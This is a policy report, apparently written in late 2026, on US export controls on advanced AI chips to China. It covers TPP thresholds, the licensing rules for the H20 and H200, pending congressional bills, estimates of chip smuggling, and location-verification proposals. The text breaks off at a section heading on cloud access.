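A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chipmakers usually count it as two operations, which explains the factor of two. One can therefore multiply the advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length. If a chip has several modes, the highest result counts.

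Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Including bit length prevents a designer from lowering the score by switching to less precise arithmetic. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations, and both give a TPP of 36,000.

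The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (15 January 2026) allows case-by-case review of license applications to export to China for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The table compares manufacturers' published specifications with these limits.

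| Chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Against the January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below both |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 | 20,918 | 6,000 | Below both |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Above both |

The MI325X is under the TPP limit by less than half a percent. The rule lists it and the H200 as examples of eligible chips, so the limit was probably set to include the MI325X. Nvidia's headline speed for the H200 is twice the figure in the table because it assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. TPP excludes that speedup. Including it would give the H200 a score of about 31,700, which is over the limit.

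Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. Limiting it counters the simple evasion of making smaller chips and selling more of them. The H200's processor covers about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. A chip a quarter of the size would have a TPP of only 3,958 but the same density, so a density limit would still cover it.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read from and write to its memory. It matters most in inference, because the processor has to read the language model's weights for each new piece of text it generates. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H200 can read them at most 69 times a second and an H20 57 times. The H20 has only 15% of the H200's TPP, but it is not much slower at answering one user at a time, so TPP alone is a poor guide to what the H20 is worth to a buyer.

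### The first rules, 2022 to 2024

Until October 2022, US chip controls mainly targeted named companies and military uses, so an ordinary Chinese cloud company could buy Nvidia's best products. BIS then required a licence for the sale to China of any chip that both scored at least 4,800 on the measure later called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a connection of exactly 600 GB/s.

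Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. They calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 in the precisions used for AI, but their connections to other chips were slower, at 400 GB/s. This is a handicap in a large training cluster, though good engineering can partly overcome it.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a test of performance density. The main control now covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries from which chips might reach China, and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

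The new rule still did not limit memory bandwidth. Nvidia designed the H20 with a great deal of fast memory, a TPP of 2,368, and a density of about 2.9, the last two just under the rule's thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2.

Two more rules dealt with Chinese companies that design their own AI chips. In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of the high-bandwidth memory those companies needed. In January 2025, after processors made by TSMC were found in Huawei's AI chips, BIS told fabs to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company vouched for it or other evidence showed that it was not.

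### The AI Diffusion rule

By early 2025 the controls covered China and several dozen other countries, but a company could still build a very large cluster in many places with little US oversight. Such a cluster might serve Chinese customers, or its owner might resell the chips. In its last week, the Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere but exempted some buyers.

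The rule had three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy with few restrictions. China, Russia and the other embargoed countries stayed under a presumption of denial. Most countries were in the middle tier, and each had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and approved cloud companies could exceed it if they met security standards and kept most of their computing in top-tier countries. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the closed models trained with the most compute.

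The cap was set in total processing performance (TPP), so it did not depend on any particular chip, but a fixed total quickly becomes outdated in a market that more than triples each year. Middle-tier governments, including Israel, India and Switzerland, also disliked being ranked below other US partners. Chipmakers warned that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how this left companies unsure whether they still had to follow earlier guidance that the rule had restated. The uncertainty lasted until November 2026, when BIS removed most of the rule's text.

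### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, citing the chip's memory and connection speeds, which the 2023 rule did not cover. It imposed the requirement by letter and did not publish a new threshold. In July it reversed its position and said it would grant licences.

In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 as a condition of the licences. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind these rules, forbids charging a fee for a licence. BIS never turned the deal into a regulation. The deal also raised little money. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended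 in October 2025, after Beijing had told Chinese companies not to buy the chip.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) attributes the reasoning to David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. Sacks thought it was better to preserve American leverage by having Chinese AI run on American chips than to give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market through a ban. Earlier rules had aimed to limit China's computing power, but the new policy accepted more of it in exchange for revenue and continued dependence on US suppliers. Its success depends partly on whether Beijing will let Chinese companies become dependent, and Beijing's response to the H20 suggests it may not.

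### The conditions of January 2026

The January 2026 rule turned the H200 decision into regulation. An application that includes neither the required certification nor a commitment to supply it before export still faces a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to add about 100 applications a year.

The chip must be below both limits and must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. A chipmaker therefore cannot design a new product just under 21,000 TPP and sell it to China on these terms. The applicant reports the chip's specifications, including its peak power use, and explains any changes to them since launch.

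**American supply.** The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. A shortage of Blackwell chips could therefore block a sale of H200s, as it could under a strict reading of the GAIN AI Act. The exporter must also show that production for China will not divert foundry capacity from equally or more advanced chips for American users. Nvidia makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related TSMC processes, so a strict official could refuse almost any application while Blackwell is sold out. But the allowance for "normal lead times" gives a lenient official wide discretion to approve sales. The capacity condition refers only to foundries and does not mention high-bandwidth memory, one of the two components that held back output in 2025.

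**The 50% cap.** A company's total exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States for domestic use. The rule measures both quantities in total processing performance (TPP) and counts from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 1.8 million H200s to American users, it could send up to 900,000 to China. Khawam puts the actual allowance at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what Chinese fabs were expected to make in 2026. The allowance grows with every American sale, so the cap limits China's share but sets no fixed limit on the number of chips. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales and therefore no allowance.

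A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no stake in any party to the sale, must check every shipment before it leaves US customs territory. The laboratory must do the work within that territory, but it may test a sample that it selects. It confirms the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed. This would expose an exporter who shipped better chips than the licence described, but that has not been the main worry about these sales.

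The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no prohibited party will get remote access to them.

**Customer checks.** The Chinese buyer must describe how it guards the building and how it screens its own users (a know-your-customer check). The exporter sends this description to BIS with a list of intended cloud users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's approval to transfer models trained on them to anyone the licence does not cover.

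US officials can check at home whether the supply and testing conditions are met, but the conditions on users depend on what a Chinese company says about its customers and whether it keeps its word after the chips arrive. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, whom Khawam cites, found "significant verification challenges" in the certifications. The Defense Department lists Tencent, one of the likeliest buyers, as a Chinese military company. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that no permissive policy could be enforceable and also protect national security.

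Case-by-case review under the rule applies only to buyers located in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia instead, it faces a presumption of denial. This seems odd, because US officials might find it easier to inspect the chips there.

### The tariff and the deliveries

The government takes its 25% share of H200 sales to China as an import tariff. Trump imposed it by proclamation on 14 January 2026, the day before the licensing rule took effect, and exempted chips for use in American data centres. The tariff applies to chips bound for China because the licensing rule favours only exports that leave from the United States, and the testing has to happen there. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States, where its importer pays the duty, before it can go on to China.

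Imposing the charge as a tariff gives it a firmer legal basis than the H20 deal had, because Congress has authorised presidents to impose tariffs on national security grounds. Critics still question its legality, Khawam notes, and a court might consider whether a duty on goods imported only for re-export is in effect an export tax. On 1,000 chips valued at $30,000 each, the duty would be $7.5 million. If Nvidia used a full allowance of 900,000 chips at that price, the Treasury would collect almost $7 billion.

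Actual sales started far below that level. In late February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China, although the US government had approved small amounts for customers there. In March Khawam said that US licensing terms had delayed shipments and that Beijing had given large companies conditional approval to import the chips, reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. Chinese companies had expressed interest in millions of chips.

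As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public official total for H200s licensed or delivered. The Export Control Reform Act generally keeps licence applications confidential, so people outside the government learn about them from company accounts, leaks and hearings. This secrecy makes it hard for them to check the 50% cap.

### Chinese-owned firms abroad and the November 2026 rule

The half-abandoned Diffusion rule had left the question of ownership unclear, among other questions. BIS issued guidance on Chinese-owned firms abroad on 31 May 2026. The January rule had already set a presumption of denial for these firms, but the presumption matters only if the exporter knows that it needs a licence and who ultimately owns the customer.

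In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on listed companies to affiliates in which they own at least half. It suspended that rule in November after a trade truce with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a company's listing does not automatically cover a subsidiary it sets up under a new name. The separate controls on AI chips still apply if the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China.

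The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main purpose is to regulate data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Earlier rules barely covered this because they dealt with shipping chips, not using them remotely. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. That is unusual for an export rule and suggests that control of the policy had moved away from the Commerce Department.

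The rule made three other changes, as Morrison Foerster explains:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
- Fabs and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a controlled AI chip.
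- Most of the Diffusion rule is formally gone, including its control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

With the five additions, the administration has returned to part of the idea behind the Diffusion rule, that controls on China need controls on third countries. The additions cover countries with a particular risk and set no national caps. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

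### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The executive branch can loosen all of these rules overnight, which those who want strict controls see as a weakness. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act eleven days after Trump's H200 announcement. The bill would require the administration to notify Congress before approving a sale of advanced chips to China or another adversary, and Congress would have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. The committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) compares the bill to the law under which Congress has reviewed arms sales since 1976. The committee approved the bill 42–2 in January 2026.

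On 30 April, three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, followed with a Senate version. Like the House bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides chips into two classes.

"Restricted" chips would be refused automatically. They include any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 21,000, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The B200 is restricted, but the H200 and MI325X are not. The class also includes much weaker chips that first went on the market after 1 January 2026, including any with a TPP of at least 4,800. This would stop chipmakers from designing another H20, but it would also have the odd effect of banning a new chip with a third of the H200's TPP while leaving the H200 itself eligible.

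"Covered" chips would need a licence and a certification to Congress at least 30 days before approval, or 60 days if it arrived during the summer. The class has triggers for memory and connection speed as well as TPP. The memory trigger is 1,400 GB/s, so the H20, with 4,000, falls well inside it. BIS would have to send Congress the application itself, with the number of chips and the name of the buyer. It would have to certify that:

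- the buyer has not supported and will not support the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly
- the sale will not reduce the supply of chips or components such as high-bandwidth memory for Americans
- the sale will not harm the US lead in total installed computing power
- the sale will not harm national security.

Read strictly, these certifications would be close to a ban, because every chip sold to China slightly reduces the American lead and no official could honestly guarantee that a large Chinese cloud company will never help the state, even indirectly. An administration that wanted to allow sales could read them more loosely and say that a small sale does no harm. The April text would also have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones until shortly after the Commerce Department gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

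The AI OVERWATCH Act became milder as it moved into the defence bill. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks announced in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the Senate version would affirm Trump's existing ban on the most advanced chips and extend it for 18 months. The previous draft had specified two years, according to a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Commerce would still have to certify to Congress that sales of weaker chips did not harm American supply, break the rules on users or give unauthorised parties remote access, and it could not issue blanket approvals. Banks's summary does not mention the cancellation of existing licences or the freeze.

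The negotiated defence bill combines the version the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) approved in June with the one the House passed on 22 July. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed to the act's inclusion just before a 3 December hearing where senators questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about diverted chips. The paper expected Congress to pass the bill within days. If the bill became law before the end of the year, an 18-month ban would last until about June 2028, some seven months before Trump's term ends.

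An 18-month ban on Blackwell would change little at first, because BIS already presumes it will deny export licenses for chips above the January limits. But under the ban, Trump could not offer Blackwell chips to Beijing in a trade negotiation, as he offered the H200, without going back to Congress.

### The MATCH Act

The same bill contains the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracing exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which aims to push allied governments to restrict their companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Business Times names ASML among the companies that lawmakers want to restrict.

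Controls on finished chips are much less effective if China can make its own, and the United States cannot prevent that alone. ASML has never had permission to sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines, but it still sells older types of machine there. American toolmakers complain that when Washington restricts their sales, Dutch and Japanese competitors make the sale instead. Common controls would fix that problem if the allies agreed to them. Under pressure, the allies might instead develop equipment with fewer American parts, which would weaken the foreign direct product rule that gives Washington leverage over them. The Netherlands and Japan have tightened controls since 2023 after negotiations with Washington, though more slowly and narrowly than it wanted.

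### Congressional review or executive discretion

Supporters of congressional review can point out that in the year before the bill, the administration reversed itself on the H20 and then approved the H200, both times without a vote in Congress. Under the Constitution, Congress regulates foreign commerce, and presidents control exports only because Congress has delegated that power. Congress took some of it back in 1998, when it moved commercial satellites to the stricter licensing system for arms after concerns about technology reaching China.

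Congressional review would probably block very few chip sales. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the 1976 law, and none has stopped a sale, because the president can veto a resolution and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. The law has had more influence through an informal stage before the formal notice. Committee staff question officials for several weeks, and the State Department generally does not proceed while a senior committee member objects. With around 100 extra chip applications a year, two committees could do something similar for chips. Even if they did not hold up a sale, they would learn who was buying what, information that is now secret.

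One argument for executive discretion is that chip designs change every year, so a threshold set in statute may be obsolete before Congress revises it. The April bill would have prevented BIS from changing its technical limits until two years after the strategy reached Congress. Officials also have intelligence about buyers that most members of Congress do not see, and a president who can relax controls can offer to do so in exchange for Chinese concessions, for example on rare earths. Sacks agreed with a description of the bill as an assault on presidential authority. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, urged Congress in his column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to leave chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the industry.

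The need for speed is a better argument against fixed thresholds than against review. A 30-day wait is short for a sale of this size, and BIS can still tighten controls without waiting. The bargaining argument is harder to dismiss, but it conflicts with the reason for having the controls. If the chips would help China's armed forces as much as officials of both parties have said, it is hard to see what trade concession would justify selling them. If they would not, the controls are costing American companies billions of dollars for little benefit. The president needs wide discretion mainly in the middle case, where the danger is real but a trade concession could outweigh it, and it seems reasonable to ask the president to tell Congress what that concession is before the chips are shipped.

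## Smuggling and ways to check where chips are

An export licence controls a sale, but a chip can move again after the buyer receives it. Smugglers had probably taken several hundred thousand controlled chips to China by the end of 2025. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in early December 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, would require regular checks that exported chips have not been diverted.

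### How many chips have reached China

A smuggler typically uses a front company in a country with looser rules. The company orders servers, lies about who will use them, and ships them on to China. Nobody records the total smuggled, so researchers estimate it from court cases, press investigations, advertisements and customs data.

In a paper summarised in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Their probabilistic model combined several kinds of public evidence. For example, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave stock figures, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and listings of separate cards averaged 400. This implied a total stock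 of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS describes the data as patchy and likely unreliable. The total could be too high because two sellers can advertise the same chips, or too low because the largest buyers have little need of a public marketplace.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025 (90% range). An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000, which is virtually all of the smuggling at the low end of the range, a little under half at the median, and less than a fifth at the high end. Tavenner reports an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, which is within this range.

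Customs records provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Smugglers have much more reason to deceive Malaysian officials than Chinese ones, who do not enforce American rules. If each AI chip accounted for $40,000 of a server's price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 80,000 chips. But countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server contains AI chips.

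*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, cites a larger estimate of more than a million Nvidia chips reaching China through grey markets since October 2022. This estimate is less useful because it may include a lot of lawful trade. The chips were deliberately weakened models, which Nvidia could legally sell to China for much of that time.

### Two cases and a Senate hearing

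In October 2025 the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers. Prosecutors alleged that other people in the network had Nvidia's labels removed in American warehouses and replaced with labels bearing the name of an apparently fake company. The department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the day Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

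At $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. But there have been many such networks. Gregory Allen's written testimony to the House science committee cited journalists at The Information who had interviewed members of eight H100 smuggling networks in mid-2024. Each network provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million.

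The case with the most political effect concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. According to The Business Times, US prosecutors allege that a Chinese chief executive worked with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The case drew more attention after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation.

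At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). In May 2025 he had told reporters there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Newsweek, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang also denied sharing sensitive information (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

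Huang still argued for selling older-generation chips to China to keep it dependent on American technology, according to Techkoll's Swedish news digest *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). But after his testimony, Nvidia could no longer easily oppose tracking by arguing that there was no smuggling to detect.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

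Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a House version. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to support it as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. The committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. It is now part of the negotiated defence bill, which Congress had not passed by 9 December.

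Huizenga set out the Act's terms in detail in June, when he proposed adding it to the House defence bill (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Negotiators softened the companion MATCH Act before December, and they may have changed some of these terms too.

The June text covers data-centre AI chips, and computers containing them, under the export codes 3A090 and 4A090 and some related codes. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switches and any chip in the United States. Covered chips would need a "chip security mechanism" in every foreign country, including close allies. The text allows several kinds:

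- periodic inspections or inventories at the site approved for the chips
- periodic statements (attestations) that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Commerce Department considers reliable
- location signals exchanged with a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
- other methods that give Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

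Commerce would choose among these methods after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, and it could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Microsoft might only have to attest to the chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, for example, while a little-known local company might need location signals and inspections. A US company could rely on attestation only if it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

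The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. The right-hand column shows the dates if that happened on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and basic requirement | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
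| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | 2 more years | 31 December 2030 |

The May 2025 bill allowed 180 days for the basic requirement. The committee's March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), extended this to a year. It also said the final rule had to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm. By June, the bill said only that the rule "may include" that duty. Both versions made a register of every exported chip's location and user optional. Making reporting optional could matter more than the longer deadline, because the government might never learn of a failed check.

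The June text would also let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if existing export powers had not adequately addressed competition from foreign chips outside the rules. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031. The money would pay for the equivalent of ten more employees at BIS to write rules, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people could not also inspect data centres around the world, so companies would probably do most of the checking.

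### How a timed signal limits a chip's location

A landmark server is a computer in a known place, such as a data centre in Singapore. It sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The server measures how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. It has to travel both ways, so the chip can be no farther away than

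maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. For a server in Singapore, that range includes peninsular Malaysia but not Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is almost 2,000 km away. A server in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away.

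Network delay makes the test less precise. Cables rarely run straight, and routers, firewalls and the chip itself take time to process the signal. Suppose a chip is 300 km away, the signal follows 500 km of cable in each direction, and equipment adds 7 milliseconds. The reply takes 12 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 1,200 km. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply. Delay can stop an honest owner from proving where a chip is, but it cannot make a distant chip look close, because it only lengthens the reply time. A radio link could be faster than fibre because radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond in air. Allowing for that would increase the distance covered by the 10-millisecond limit to 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan.

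The secret key prevents another device from answering in the chip's place. Without it, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer while the chip was used in Shanghai. If the key cannot leave the chip, that computer has to forward each random number to Shanghai and wait for the signature. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so the reply would take at least 38 milliseconds by fibre. But if someone extracted the key, the computer in Malaysia could answer immediately, and the test would not detect that the chip had moved.

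Critics cited by CSIS argue that a state could defeat location checks with virtual private networks, proxies or artificial delays. These tricks work against methods that rely on a computer's internet address or on typical delays between places. They do not overcome the distance limit, as long as the key and the server are secure.

Even a successful test gives only a rough location at one moment. As CSIS points out, a chip in Singapore might be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and timing cannot reveal which. The test would also add little for H200s sold legally to China, because it places a chip only within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide and so cannot show whether the buyer has passed it to a military laboratory in the same city.

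A missing reply is harder to interpret, because some data centres have no outside internet connection for security reasons and large cloud companies do not run all their chips all the time. Treating every missing reply as smuggling would produce many false accusations. The June text allows reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism, and an inspection could then settle doubtful cases.

### The dispute over feasibility

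In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". CCIA, which represents computer and communications companies, joined the association and other industry groups in asking lawmakers to work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on a technical evaluation first.

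Nvidia belongs to the association, but Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that in private technical discussions the company's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

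Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his account is not neutral, but other evidence suggests that basic tracking is feasible. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Smugglers, unlike customers who want to track their own chips, have a reason to fool it. Nvidia may be able to build a location check quickly, but perhaps nobody yet knows how well it would withstand a determined attack.

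The June text also addresses part of the industry's objection. It does not direct Commerce to require location hardware that physically changes the chip, and it allows inspections and attestations, which involve no new technology. Commerce would have to study feasibility and cost before writing the rule, but Congress would already have imposed the duty, and the industry groups wanted the study to come first.

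Cost seems a weak objection to location signals. CSIS, which is sceptical of the Act, estimates that a firmware update would cost under $1 million and that a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Companies would also have to pay for audits, investigations and legal work, but designing one leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. The time needed to set up the global network of trusted servers may be a bigger problem, because it did not exist when CSIS wrote in 2025.

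### Hardware security, foreign buyers and China

Hackers might use a flaw in a chip's location-reporting feature to map a company's data centres or get into its computers. Nvidia has said that backdoors and remote shut-off switches would be a gift to hackers. Supporters of location checks reply that a check does not need access to customers' data or control over the chip, and that a driver or software update could add it. The June text requires Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms. That requirement lowers the risk but cannot remove it, since any new code may contain mistakes.

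Foreign customers might also distrust chips that report to a network the US government requires. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are but argues that a government mandate would suggest growing American control over the technology. CSIS compares the Act to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, a US-backed encryption device that gave the government access to the keys. Foreign competitors used the controversy to sell alternatives.

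Six companies argue the reverse in a letter described in NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They expect verification to bring more sales, faster export approvals and access to new markets. This is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where the November 2026 rule made buyers subject to licensing because of diversion. An honest buyer there could benefit from being able to prove that its chips had not been moved. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend where it could relax controls on chips with security mechanisms, but would not have to relax any. A firm promise of faster licences would give buyers a better reason to accept tracking.

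China reacted before Congress had voted on the Act. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, citing claims that the chip could be tracked or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. A year later, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tracking would give China another argument for buying domestic chips, but China was already discouraging purchases of the H20. The effect on other countries seems more important because they are less settled on a supplier.

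### Inspections that give warning

Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that the Act calls for "periodic" inspections but does not say they must be random or at short notice. A dishonest company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. According to Allen's testimony, smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines.

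The final rule could require surprise visits, which the June text does not rule out, but the host country and the data centre's owner would have to let inspectors in. Inspectors could also have each chip sign a random number with its secret key, which a copied label cannot do. This check would work even in a data centre with no internet connection. Location signals and inspections are therefore more useful together, but the June text would let Commerce accept just one of them.

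### Checking location and limiting use

If a location check finds a chip in Shanghai, the United States can investigate the reseller and refuse to supply it again, but the chip keeps working. Other proposals include a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which would stop it from working outside an approved area. Either could make a smuggled chip worthless to its buyer, but the risks are much greater than with a location check. A mistaken location alert might lead to an unnecessary inspection, while a mistaken shutdown could stop an honest customer's data centre. An attacker who took control of a kill switch might stop thousands of chips at once.

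| Measure | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US government checks on exported goods | Existing legal power |
| Required inspections, attestations or location signals | Chip Security Act; not yet passed |
| Voluntary monitoring with Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Product |
| Timed location checks through a global network of trusted servers | Proposal and research |
| Licences that a chip must verify before it can connect | Bill planned for 2027 |
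| Kill switches and geofencing | Proposals and research; no US requirement |

Under the June text, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's function. This is weaker than a ban because the text also leaves Commerce's other export powers intact. Foster wants to go further than the Act, and told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences to operate advanced GPUs. A chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. His proposal would turn a location check into a condition for using chips, and would need far stronger safeguards against error and attack.

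## Access to chips through the cloud

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether a company in Shanghai is renting it. The renter sends data and programs over the internet and receives the results the same way. Until November 2026, US export rules mostly did not restrict these rentals, so Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not lawfully buy.

### Why renting was not an export

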